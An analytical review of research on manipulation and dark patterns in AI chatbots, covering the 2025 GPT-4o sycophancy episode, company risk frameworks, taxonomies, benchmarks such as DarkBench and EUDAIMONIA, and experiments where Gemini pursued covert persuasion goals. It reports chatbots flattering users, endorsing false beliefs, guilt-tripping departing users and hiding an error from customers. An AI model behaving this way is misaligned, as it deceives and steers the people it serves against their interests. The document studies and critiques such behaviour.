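On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, including obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores were good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

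OpenAI's update is the closest real example of what Williams and colleagues simulated, and it supports their warning about user ratings. But it was not a controlled test, because OpenAI changed several things at once. There is also no evidence that the update led the model to flatter vulnerable people in particular. The model seems to have flattered nearly everyone, and users noticed within days. It would probably have stayed in use longer if it had flattered only 2% of them.

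### Company thresholds for persuasion and manipulation

Ten days before it released the update, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for identifying dangerous abilities in new models and deciding what safeguards they need. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI graded four categories of risk from "low" to "critical": persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

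OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the change as a sharper focus on the most important risks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". According to Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

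OpenAI has a point that a flattering chatbot is less dangerous than a biological weapon. Testing for persuasive ability under the old category would probably have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update anyway, because a model can flatter people constantly without being unusually good at changing their minds.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September of that year that its Frontier Safety Framework would include a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) gives the full definition, which covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) described the threshold as "exploratory" when it published its studies with human participants in March 2026.

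Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, according to a commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This version still lists harmful manipulation under "misuse" and has a separate section on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The commentary criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

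Google's threshold therefore addresses a different danger from the one that Bostrom, Kenton and Carroll described. It covers only what people might do with a persuasive model to cause large effects in high-stakes settings. If a companion chatbot has learned to make lonely people feel guilty for leaving, no one is misusing it, and its effect on each person may be small. It would fall outside Google's manipulation threshold and all three categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

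### How the definitions compare with earlier ones

Researchers still had no standard definition in October 2026. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulation, defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This restores the requirement of secrecy, which El-Sayed and colleagues left out, and extends it to the purpose of the influence. A chatbot's guilt-inducing plea to a user who is saying goodbye could meet part of the definition, since the user may not know that the company wants longer conversations. But the steering must also be covert, and the user can see the plea.

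The table compares these definitions with those from captology and the study of dark patterns.

| Definition | Whose intention matters | Must it be hidden? | What counts as harm | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg's persuasive technology | The designer, distributor or user | No | Left to ethics | Changes in behaviour and attitudes |
| Gray and colleagues' dark patterns (2024) | Nobody's | No | Impaired choice | Audits and experiments |
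| *Alignment of Language Agents* | Nobody's, but the response must benefit the system | No | None required | No established method |
| Carroll and colleagues | Possibly the system's | Probably | A change for the worse | Causal diagrams, simulations and user studies |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Nobody's | No | Weakened decision-making, and any bad outcome | Detection programs and tests with people |
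| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Nobody's, but the steering must serve a hidden objective | Yes | Not part of the definition | Changes in belief |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A person who might misuse the model | No | Large changes in high-stakes settings | Tests with people |

Safety researchers mainly added the idea of an incentive, which explains why a system might learn to manipulate people when nobody asked it to. Fogg had excluded unintended effects from captology. Researchers on dark patterns gradually stopped requiring intent, but apart from Brignull's remarks on A/B testing, they mostly studied finished designs. Safety researchers were well behind on measurement. By 2023 others had counted dark patterns on thousands of websites, while Carroll and colleagues still described methods for measuring manipulation by language models as preliminary.

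These papers also made limited use of earlier research on captology and dark patterns. *Alignment of Language Agents* draws on philosophers such as Noggle and Barnhill but cites neither Fogg nor Brignull. Carroll and colleagues cite both, along with Kaptein's work on persuasion profiles and Kampik's on coercive technology, but they give dark patterns only a short paragraph, which notes that people generally craft them by hand. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment as evidence that praise from a computer can build trust. Their paper lists defaults and decoys among its mechanisms but cites no classification of dark patterns, although several existing classifications included both.

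Williams and colleagues compare their results with research on recommenders and other language models. Their booking assistant hid an error from customers who needed to know about it. This would count as sneaking under Gray's 2018 classification.

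## Applying dark-pattern categories to chatbots, 2022–2026

Williams and colleagues' booking assistant fits an existing dark-pattern category because hiding an error in a sentence is much like hiding it on a screen. Flattery and feigned sadness are harder to place in lists written for websites and apps. As late as 2024, *Listening to the Voices*, a study of ethical problems in conversational interfaces, noted that dark-pattern researchers had paid such interfaces little attention. Some of the first attempts to fill this gap concerned voice assistants.

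### Speakers, complaints and notifications

In 2022, new customers could join Amazon Prime by talking to an Echo Dot, a small speaker that runs Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. If they asked Alexa to cancel, it sent them to a website. Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) found this while using the speaker and reported it in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*. They considered it manipulative because joining was much easier than leaving, but acknowledged that the designers might only have been working around the limits of speech, which conveys less at once than a screen does.

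They identified six properties of voice interfaces that can make a design deceptive, on purpose or by accident:

- A voice is often only one way of using a service, so a company can put an unwelcome option somewhere less convenient.
- Users cannot see which commands are available.
- A speaker can interrupt anyone in the room.
- The same voice may speak for Amazon and for an outside developer, so users may not know who is asking them for information.
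- Speech runs in one direction, and users may have to sit through a suggestion before they get what they asked for.
- A voice can change its tone or volume, for example by reading out the instructions for cancelling more quietly.

For each property, Owens and colleagues chose one deceptive exchange and one ordinary one. They presented the exchanges to 93 American smart speaker owners, each of whom rated three. Participants called the deceptive exchanges problematic 41% of the time and the ordinary ones 8%.

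Responses to individual scenarios varied widely around the average. When an assistant answered a request for a list of installed apps by advertising other apps, 71% found it problematic. Only 8% objected to an unexplained notification sound. In the cleanest comparison, two versions used the same words, but one gave the cancellation instructions at a lower volume. Nine of 24 people found the quieter version problematic, compared with six of 24 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

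Some participants had not noticed the trick, and others had noticed it but thought it normal. One of them said that companies always push people to stay when they cancel online. If that attitude is common, dark patterns on websites have made the same treatment more acceptable elsewhere.

In *Rules Of Engagement* (2022), Mildner, Savino and colleagues proposed scoring conversational interfaces on five dimensions taken from research on dark patterns. In 2023, another team collected 69 complaints about chatbots from various websites and sorted them using 16 established types of dark pattern. They found some dark patterns, but most of the bad experiences came from defects, high expectations or confusing interactions. Complaints are a poor way to find flattery, because people rarely complain about a chatbot that agrees with them unless the flattery is as crude as it was in the 2025 GPT-4o update.

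Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2023), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, studied software that addresses people as if it were a person, including phone notifications and self-checkout machines. They asked 80 smartphone users about messages that had annoyed them. Eleven of the 80 then spent a week recording notifications whose wording bothered them, and took part in interviews and workshops. Alberts and colleagues identified four manipulative tactics in the answers: playing on emotions, being pushy, "mothering" the user, and being passive-aggressive. They collected these examples in 2022, when notifications such as "I miss you" could already make people feel guilty without a modern language model.

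Alberts and colleagues call these tactics social dark patterns. They distinguish them from social anti-patterns, such as a mass message that pretends to be personal, which put users off for reasons the designers failed to anticipate. They say they use "dark pattern" regardless of intention, but their test for an anti-pattern is what the designers anticipated, which is hard to separate from what the designers intended. A guilt-inducing message that nobody planned could therefore belong to either class.

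### Two lists for language models

Shi and colleagues listed 11 types of dark pattern for language models. They started with types from research on interfaces and AI, then compared them with 482 chatbot or language-model incidents from two public databases. Six of the 11 types, including simulated intimacy and posing as a licensed professional, came from the incidents. This suggests that older lists leave out many of the dark patterns found in chatbots.

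In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, which presents a taxonomy developed from older lists. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected dark patterns that researchers had described in any technology, removed those that did not seem relevant to chatbots, and worked out what form the rest might take in a conversation. They then looked for examples in current products and grouped the patterns by theme.

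The size of the original collection is unclear. Joshi and colleagues mention "hundreds" of existing taxonomies, while the Social Science Research Council mentions hundreds of existing patterns in a notice. Hundreds of patterns seems more likely, given that Gray and colleagues merged only ten lists in 2024. Joshi and colleagues describe the filtering only briefly, so readers cannot tell which patterns the team rejected or why.

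They ended with 37 patterns in five groups. Four entries in their summary table have two names, and the total is 37 only if each name counts separately.

| Group | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI promises to keep a secret, though the company can use the chat |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | Replika, a companion app, advertises a companion "that truly cares" |
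| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser for the next one |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion chatbot seems disappointed that the user is leaving |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that only paying users can open |

Some of the examples are convincing. When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although Joshi and colleagues say that employees of chatbot companies may routinely read conversations. In another, a ChatGPT message suggests taking a break after a long session. The button to continue is large, black and labelled "Keep chatting", while the option to stop is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful". This design fits what Gray and colleagues called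 interface interference in 2018, and it has little to do with language models.

Other examples are weaker. Joshi and colleagues describe "safety blackmail", in which a company uses a stressful moment to ask for more data than it needs. In their example, ChatGPT offers to help interpret a user's laboratory results if she shares them, and advises her to leave out her name and ID number. But a doctor would also need to see the results to interpret them. The researchers also classify requests by ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for room dimensions, after a question about furniture, as "privacy Zuckering".

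The taxonomy shows which patterns could apply to chatbots, but not how common they are. For some patterns, the evidence is a press report or a single exchange with one product, and Joshi and colleagues warn that a model may answer differently next time. Other patterns have no examples, as the researchers had seen no chatbot that made users pay to avoid losing something they already had, and no evidence that companies were deliberately targeting users at vulnerable moments. They still write that their findings point to the "prevalence" of several patterns, which is a stronger claim than a collection of examples can support.

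### Three cases and six attributes

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer's six attributes are a stricter test than a list of dark patterns, because they describe how a design affects a person's choices and information. The table applies them to three things chatbots do.

| Attribute | Keeping conversations by default | Agreeing with a false belief | Expressing hurt at a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Fits, since only refusing takes effort | Fails, since the user is not choosing between options | Fits, since only leaving brings guilt |
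| Restrictive | Fits if users cannot opt out | Fails, since the user can still ask for criticism | Fails, since the user can close the app |
| Covert | Partly, since people may not notice a default | Partly, since users may not know that training rewards agreement | Partly, since the words are visible but the company's interest may not be |
| Disparate treatment | Only if some users get a worse default | Partly, since people who are wrong get worse answers | Only if some users get more pressure |
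| Deceptive | Only if someone misdescribes the practice | Fits | Fits if the user believes the chatbot is hurt |
| Information hiding | Fits if the setting is hard to find | Fits if the answer leaves out important objections | Mostly fails |

Keeping conversations by default is the easiest case for these categories, because it concerns a setting rather than a reply. ChatGPT's arrangement is asymmetric because it saves chats unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary one. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work when the system deleted the whole chat history. Meta AI is also restrictive, because it does not let people opt out of having their chats used for training.

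An auditor could check such settings much as Nouwens and colleagues checked cookie notices. The main difficulty is choosing a fair version for comparison. Many people want a chatbot to save their conversations for later but may not want the company to train a model on them. A neutral design would ask about the two separately, so that users could keep their history without contributing to training.

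**Agreeing with a false belief.** Joshi and colleagues cite a man whose chatbot reportedly convinced him, over several weeks, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could change the world. Two of the attributes do not apply here because the chatbot did not present him with a set of options. He could have typed "What is wrong with my formula?" as easily as anything else.

The label "deceptive" fits the chatbot's answer, but it also fits every other false statement, including honest mistakes. "Information hiding" is similarly broad. The chatbot should have mentioned the flaws in the formula, but every answer leaves something out, so someone has to decide which omissions matter.

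Sycophancy can be seen as a form of disparate treatment. If two people ask about the same claim from opposite sides and the chatbot agrees with both, the one who is wrong gets worse information because of what she already believed. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer had in mind groups such as game players who do not pay. Williams and colleagues' models, which gave harmful advice mainly to gullible users, fit that idea more closely than ordinary sycophancy does.

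Shi and colleagues group excessive agreement and flattery with confirmshaming because all three influence people through their feelings. The comparison is strained. Confirmshaming attaches shame to one choice, as in a link that reads "No, I don't care about films", while an agreeable chatbot praises whatever the user thinks. That praise may do a lot of damage, but it doesn't steer everyone in the same direction.

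The user can choose to stay or leave, but a chatbot that expresses hurt at a goodbye makes leaving more unpleasant. This design is therefore asymmetric, like the insulting link on the film service's site. It is not restrictive, because the user can still close the app in a second.

Whether it is deceptive depends on the user. Someone who thinks her companion is really suffering has probably formed a false belief. Someone who knows she is talking to a program may feel guilty anyway, just as the people in Fogg and Nass's experiment enjoyed praise they knew was empty. In her case, the chatbot seems to do wrong by exploiting a decent habit of caring about anyone who appears to be hurt, and the attributes don't cover that. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a separate class of "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for human-like systems, and the social dark patterns that Alberts and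 colleagues describe would also cover her case.

The asymmetry also varies from one reply to the next. De Freitas and colleagues had a language model chat with six companion apps and say goodbye, collecting 200 farewell replies from each app. According to Joshi and colleagues, the chatbots tried to prolong the conversation by such means in 37% of cases. Whether a cancel button is four menus deep is a yes-or-no question, but how often an app pleads with departing users has to be described by a rate, and someone has to decide what rate is too high.

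The six attributes describe choice architecture, so they apply only to the extent that the user has a choice. A data setting has clear options, a goodbye has roughly two, and a conversation about mathematics may have none. A behaviour can count as a dark pattern without having all six attributes, since Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer described dark patterns as sharing a family resemblance. But if "deceptive" is the attribute that fits a behaviour best, the attributes cannot distinguish a dark pattern from an error.

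### Patterns that nobody designed

Joshi and colleagues judge patterns from the user's side, whether or not the developer intended the behaviour. They accept that a model's replies can surprise its developer. But developers choose the training data, training goals and standing instructions, and can tune a model to be friendlier or to keep people talking. They add that some products have dark patterns that others lack, and take this as a sign that the patterns often result from design choices, even when nobody chose a particular reply.

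If one companion app begs people to stay and another wishes them good night, the begging is not an inevitable result of using a language model. This comparison is a good answer to a company that says it could not have done otherwise. But it isn't enough to establish which choice caused the begging, or whether anyone at the company knew.

The argument also works only when products differ. If every developer trained its models on users' ratings and every chatbot flattered users as a result, the products would be alike, even though all the companies had made the same avoidable choice. The report's own examples are too few to establish differences between products, because many are single exchanges that a model might not repeat. Giving many models the same prompts several times would be a better test.

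Shi and colleagues leave intent out for a more practical reason. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer designed a behaviour or it emerged in training. They also explicitly do not attribute intent to the model. They showed 34 regular users, all under 30, pairs of replies with and without a dark pattern, and asked who was responsible. Some blamed the companies and developers, others the model, and others the users themselves.

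Interviews with developers suggest that intent was a poor guide to dark patterns even when people wrote a chatbot's replies by hand. In *Uncovering Drivers for the Integration of Dark Patterns in Conversational Agents* (2023), Kollmer, Hauser and colleagues found six causes, including time pressure, an inexperienced team and a poor understanding of users. None of these three is a plan to deceive anyone, though a fourth, the dominance of assertive stakeholders, may sometimes involve one.

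*Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* treats intention as a key difference between deceptive patterns and anti-patterns. By that standard, some of what Kollmer and colleagues call dark patterns would be anti-patterns, as would most of what a model learns without its developer's knowledge.

Critics of the broader usage can point out that Joshi and colleagues' own list includes hallucination, in which a chatbot confidently gives false or unsupported information. A chatbot that gives a student the wrong date for a battle, off by ten years, has misled her, but the company gains nothing and the answer doesn't push her towards any decision. If this is a dark pattern, the term means little more than "bad answer", and a developer who wanted to remove dark patterns would not know whether to make the model more accurate or to stop rewarding it for long conversations.

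Joshi and colleagues concede that hallucination may be a technical problem, but argue that it becomes seriously misleading when a model presents doubtful information with authority because it prioritizes smooth conversation and seeming helpful over the truth. Their point about tone is fair, since training on human feedback may well reward confidence. But this would make the unjustified confidence the dark pattern, rather than the factual error itself, such as a wrong date.

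The definition can be narrowed without requiring intent again. Shi and colleagues say the defining property of these patterns is that they predictably shift users away from their own interests, although some of their 11 types, such as undisclosed training data, do not obviously do so. *Beyond Dark Patterns* requires the designer or owner to benefit at the user's expense. Together, the two conditions would exclude the wrong date, an accident that helps nobody, but include a chatbot whose invented facts regularly favoured its owner's products.

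The three cases also differ in whether they meet these conditions. Using people's chats for training by default meets both if users would have refused when asked, because the company gets the data every time. A chatbot's expressions of hurt meet both if they are frequent enough to be predictable and the app earns more when people stay longer. A sycophantic model predictably agrees with false beliefs, but someone would still have to show that the company benefits, for instance by keeping more customers.

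These conditions require more evidence than a list does. Researchers need enough conversations to tell whether a chatbot's behavior is a recurring pattern or an isolated case. They also need to know what the company gains from the pattern, and the best evidence of that is usually inside the company, as it was in the Amazon case.

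## Benchmarks that count dark patterns in language models, 2025–2026

One way to distinguish a chatbot's recurring behaviour from one-off responses is to give many models the same prompts and count how often their answers show a particular pattern. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. The project grew out of short research events run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that also paid for the computing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, gave the team a grant.

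The paper by Kran and colleagues begins with Brignull's dark patterns and cites Gray's classification and the Mathur team's crawl of shopping websites. AI safety funding paid for the work, which builds on interface research. Brignull's website now includes the paper in its reading list.

### Six patterns and 660 prompts

Kran and colleagues described each pattern, wrote some prompts by hand to provoke it, and had language models write more in the same style. After reviewing the results and rewording some, they had 660 prompts, an average of 110 per pattern. They say they adapted three patterns from earlier research and introduced three new ones. Judging by their comparison with Brignull's list, the adapted ones are brand bias, user retention and sneaking.

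| Pattern | What counts | Closest types on Brignull's list | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products look better than rivals' | Disguised ads, comparison prevention | 29% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user | Nagging | 77% |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | Sneaking, trick wording | 79% |
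| Sycophancy | Being even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | Fake social proof, in part | 13% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | None | 35% |
| Harmful generation | Producing content that could hurt the user or society | None | 55% |

Some of these links are loose. For Gray, "sneaking" means hiding information from customers, but in DarkBench it includes a model softening a blunt opinion when the user asked only for grammar corrections.

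Nine of Brignull's 16 types of dark pattern have no counterpart in DarkBench, mostly because they depend on screens or billing. Kran and colleagues left out confirmshaming partly because they thought chatbots rarely manipulate emotions that way. That may be true of general assistants, but not of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

The team tested 14 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. They collected one answer from each model to each prompt, 9,240 in all, using a setting that removes most of the randomness from the choice of words. This makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary in normal use.

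Three of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged whether each answer showed the pattern. Three people judged 1,680 examples as a check. In one conversation, a user asked the chatbot to talk to her every day because it seemed friendly. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to, while Claude 3 Opus said it enjoyed such conversations but could not commit to daily ones.

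### What the 48% average means

On average, 48% of answers showed the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The overall figure is the mean of the six category rates:

(29 + 77 + 79 + 13 + 35 + 55) / 6 = 48

The overall average weights each pattern equally, however harmful or common it is. The three adapted patterns average 62%, and the three new ones 34%. Kran and colleagues tried nine patterns before settling on six, and a different six could have produced a quite different overall average.

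The choice of categories also affects the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a slightly lower average than GPT-4o, 53% against 55%. If the harmful generation category is excluded, Gemini's average rises to 57% and GPT-4o's falls to 50%.

The 48% figure also depends on which model judges the answers. The team used three judges, but the headline figures are identical to GPT-4o's alone. Gemini flagged dark patterns in 43% of the same answers and Claude in 32%. The published agreement figures between the judges and the human annotators imply that the annotators found dark patterns in about 35% of the answers they checked. For sneaking, the human figure was roughly half and GPT-4o's was about three-quarters, so the 79% rate is probably too high, even for these prompts.

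Because a judge might also favour models from its own family, Kran and colleagues used several judges and compared each one's scores for its own family with the other judges' scores for that family. The judges were generally consistent, but Gemini rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the others did.

This supports the broad ranking well. All three judges gave the four Claude models the lowest rates, so favouritism by the Claude judge cannot explain Anthropic's lead. It is weaker support for the 48% figure, which comes from one judge. The later *SteeringSafety* (2025) reuses DarkBench's prompts and also uses GPT-4o as the only judge of the responses to them.

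### Do the prompts measure dark patterns?

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that definitions of abstract concepts were often missing or disputed. Kran and colleagues define their six patterns, but some definitions cover behaviour that few people would call a dark pattern.

Harmful generation is the most doubtful category. Kran and colleagues describe dark patterns as practices that manipulate users' behaviour against their intentions. One prompt asks for a persuasive essay in which a hypothetical doctor explains why starvation diets are healthy. A model that writes this essay may do harm, but it has not tricked the user, who got what she asked for.

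They reply that harmful generation has no potential benefits, is universally undesirable, and covers a risk that older lists did not address. These are reasons to test for it, but not to include it in an average for dark patterns. Developers already have other benchmarks for dangerous content.

Many of the user retention prompts come from people who say they are lonely or have had a terrible day, and who ask the chatbot to be a friend. A warm reply can count as a dark pattern, even though a cold one might be worse for the user. As with cookie notices, somebody has to decide which version is neutral. Without an agreed example of a good reply, the 77% rate probably counts both ordinary kindness and attempts to keep people talking.

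These rates also cannot show how common the patterns are in ordinary conversations. The crawl of shopping websites recorded what shops were already showing visitors, whereas Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke the behaviour they were counting. They call it "expected behavior" that models often show dark patterns under such conditions. They put more weight on the differences between models, which is reasonable because every model received the same prompts.

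However, their abstract also states that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, which a model's answers cannot establish. Llama may recommend itself because Meta trained it to, or because its training data contained many descriptions of Llama.

The tests also left out the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, a limitation Kran and colleagues acknowledge. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, compares answers from the chat interface with those from the API that researchers normally use. It notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use.

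### DarkBench+

The models that Kran and colleagues tested are long superseded. Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DarkBench+*, tested nearly 40 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. They divided their test into 10 categories and 24 subcategories, keeping the original six categories and adding four:

- Asymmetry abuse takes advantage of something the user admits not knowing, for example by recommending a choice that benefits the developer.
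- Substantive evasion avoids a difficult question while appearing to answer it.
- Credibility hijacking presents a model's reasoning in a way that makes its answer seem more reliable than it is.
- Sophistry uses fallacies or selective evidence within that reasoning.

The last two apply only to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Liu and colleagues took a majority vote among three judges, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were again among the tested models. The average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. In both languages, the rate was above 70% for user retention and below 5% for anthropomorphisation. Closed models had a somewhat lower rate (25.8%) than models anyone can download (31.4%). Neither larger size nor written reasoning consistently lowered the rate. The ten reasoning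 models tested for credibility hijacking and sophistry showed each in about 27% of cases.

Llama 3 70B was in both studies. Its rate was 61% in DarkBench and, for the same six categories in English, 32% in DarkBench+. Its rate for anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero. The model had not improved, so the difference must come from the prompts, judges and scoring. The overall fall from 48% to 29% is therefore not reliable evidence of progress.

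Liu and colleagues used a particularly questionable scoring rule that excluded answers in which a model refused a request for safety reasons. A model that refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and complied with the other ten would score 100% for harmful generation, the same as a model that never refused.

Liu and colleagues report an English average of 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, but the model's eight category rates average 16.8%, which would still be the lowest in the study. They also conclude that Chinese models generally behave better in Chinese than in English, and name the GLM series as an example, but two of the three GLM models did slightly better in English.

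### Real messages and models of 2026

The most useful results for models of 2026 come from *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Huang, Zhu and colleagues object that DarkBench and similar tests rely on artificial prompts. They selected 322 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had language models rewrite other messages from the collection to produce 647 more.

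Huang and colleagues check whether answers break any of nine rules, which cover behaviour such as unrequested flattery, claims to have feelings, and attempts to prolong a conversation. They pair each message only with the rules it is likely to test, for a total of 3,147 checks.

| Model | Released | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
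| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

These figures are better evidence of progress than a comparison of DarkBench with DarkBench+, because every model was tested on the same messages. But the improvement is uneven. DeepSeek and Qwen models still failed around 60% of the checks, and even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of those on whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a person.

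The judge was Claude Opus 4.6. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranking hardly changed.

These rates do not measure prevalence, even though the messages are real. Violations are rare in ordinary conversation, so Huang and colleagues searched 3.2 million messages for ones that ChatGPT had answered badly. They then kept only the checks that at least one of three older models had failed. Grok-4.7's 13.8% is therefore its failure rate on checks chosen because earlier models failed them, and its rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

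### Patterns that build up over a conversation

DarkBench records one answer to each prompt, so it cannot detect whether a chatbot becomes more flattering or possessive as a conversation goes on. Kran and colleagues do not list this as a limitation.

Sycophancy had the lowest rate in DarkBench, but its rate could depend heavily on how a model was questioned. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared direct questions about contested topics with debates in which a simulated user argued for a position. Sycophancy was two to three times as common in the debates. Many models that had seemed to hold an opinion began to mirror the user's when the user argued, although two of the 13 mostly kept their own.

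Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable but a later one was not. Grok-4.7 again did best, but failed 20.1% of the checks. Part of the increase is automatic, because a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth on opening messages to 14th on longer conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech more often.

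Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, studied when different techniques appear by running 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Vague or misleading framing was more common early on, while emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence appeared mainly in the later turns. A benchmark that stops after one answer would miss most of the behaviour that makes companion chatbots worrying.

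Yue and colleagues also found that simulated users resisted less when a model's manipulation score was higher. GPT-4o simulated those users and judged both the manipulation and the resistance, so this is weak evidence about people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which human participants make a choice after each dark pattern the researchers plant in the conversation.

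## Experiments on people who talk to persuasive models, 2025–2026

From 2025, several teams tested whether manipulative answers change real people's minds, which benchmarks with simulated users cannot show. They randomly assigned participants to different chatbots, or to the same chatbot with different instructions, and compared what the groups believed or did afterwards. Luguri and Strahilevitz had also used random assignment to test dark patterns, but everyone in a group saw the same screen, while each chatbot conversation was different.

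### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third read six cards that together favoured one side. The others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and it also argued for one side.

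The researchers gave the model one of two sets of private instructions, both of which included a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. Under "explicit steering", they also ordered the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they prescribed no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Participants who began on the opposite side counted as having changed their minds if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who began neutral or in agreement counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

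Participants could also act on their final opinion with money. In the policy experiments they could donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In health they compared two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only at the end.

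The paper reports its main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the policy experiments, 174 card readers changed their minds and 379 did not, so their odds were 174/379, or 0.46. Among people who talked to the model with only a covert goal, 232 changed their minds and 276 did not, so their odds were 232/276, or 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two groups.

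People were about 45% more likely to change their minds after talking to the model (46% versus 31%), not 83% more likely. To make this clear, the table converts the paper's counts into percentages.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed their minds | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
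| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed their minds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed their minds | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

### More manipulation, similar effects

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, taken from El-Sayed and colleagues' work on mechanisms. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of answers when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes (the three in the table and signing a petition). The number of manipulative cues was therefore a poor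 predictor of how much the model influenced people.

Only about 500 people in each group could change their minds about a policy, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The team also counted cues only in the policy conversations, because it had checked the judge only on that subject. In the other two subjects, finance and health, orders to manipulate significantly increased the share of people who strengthened a belief. In health, they also significantly increased the share who changed their minds.

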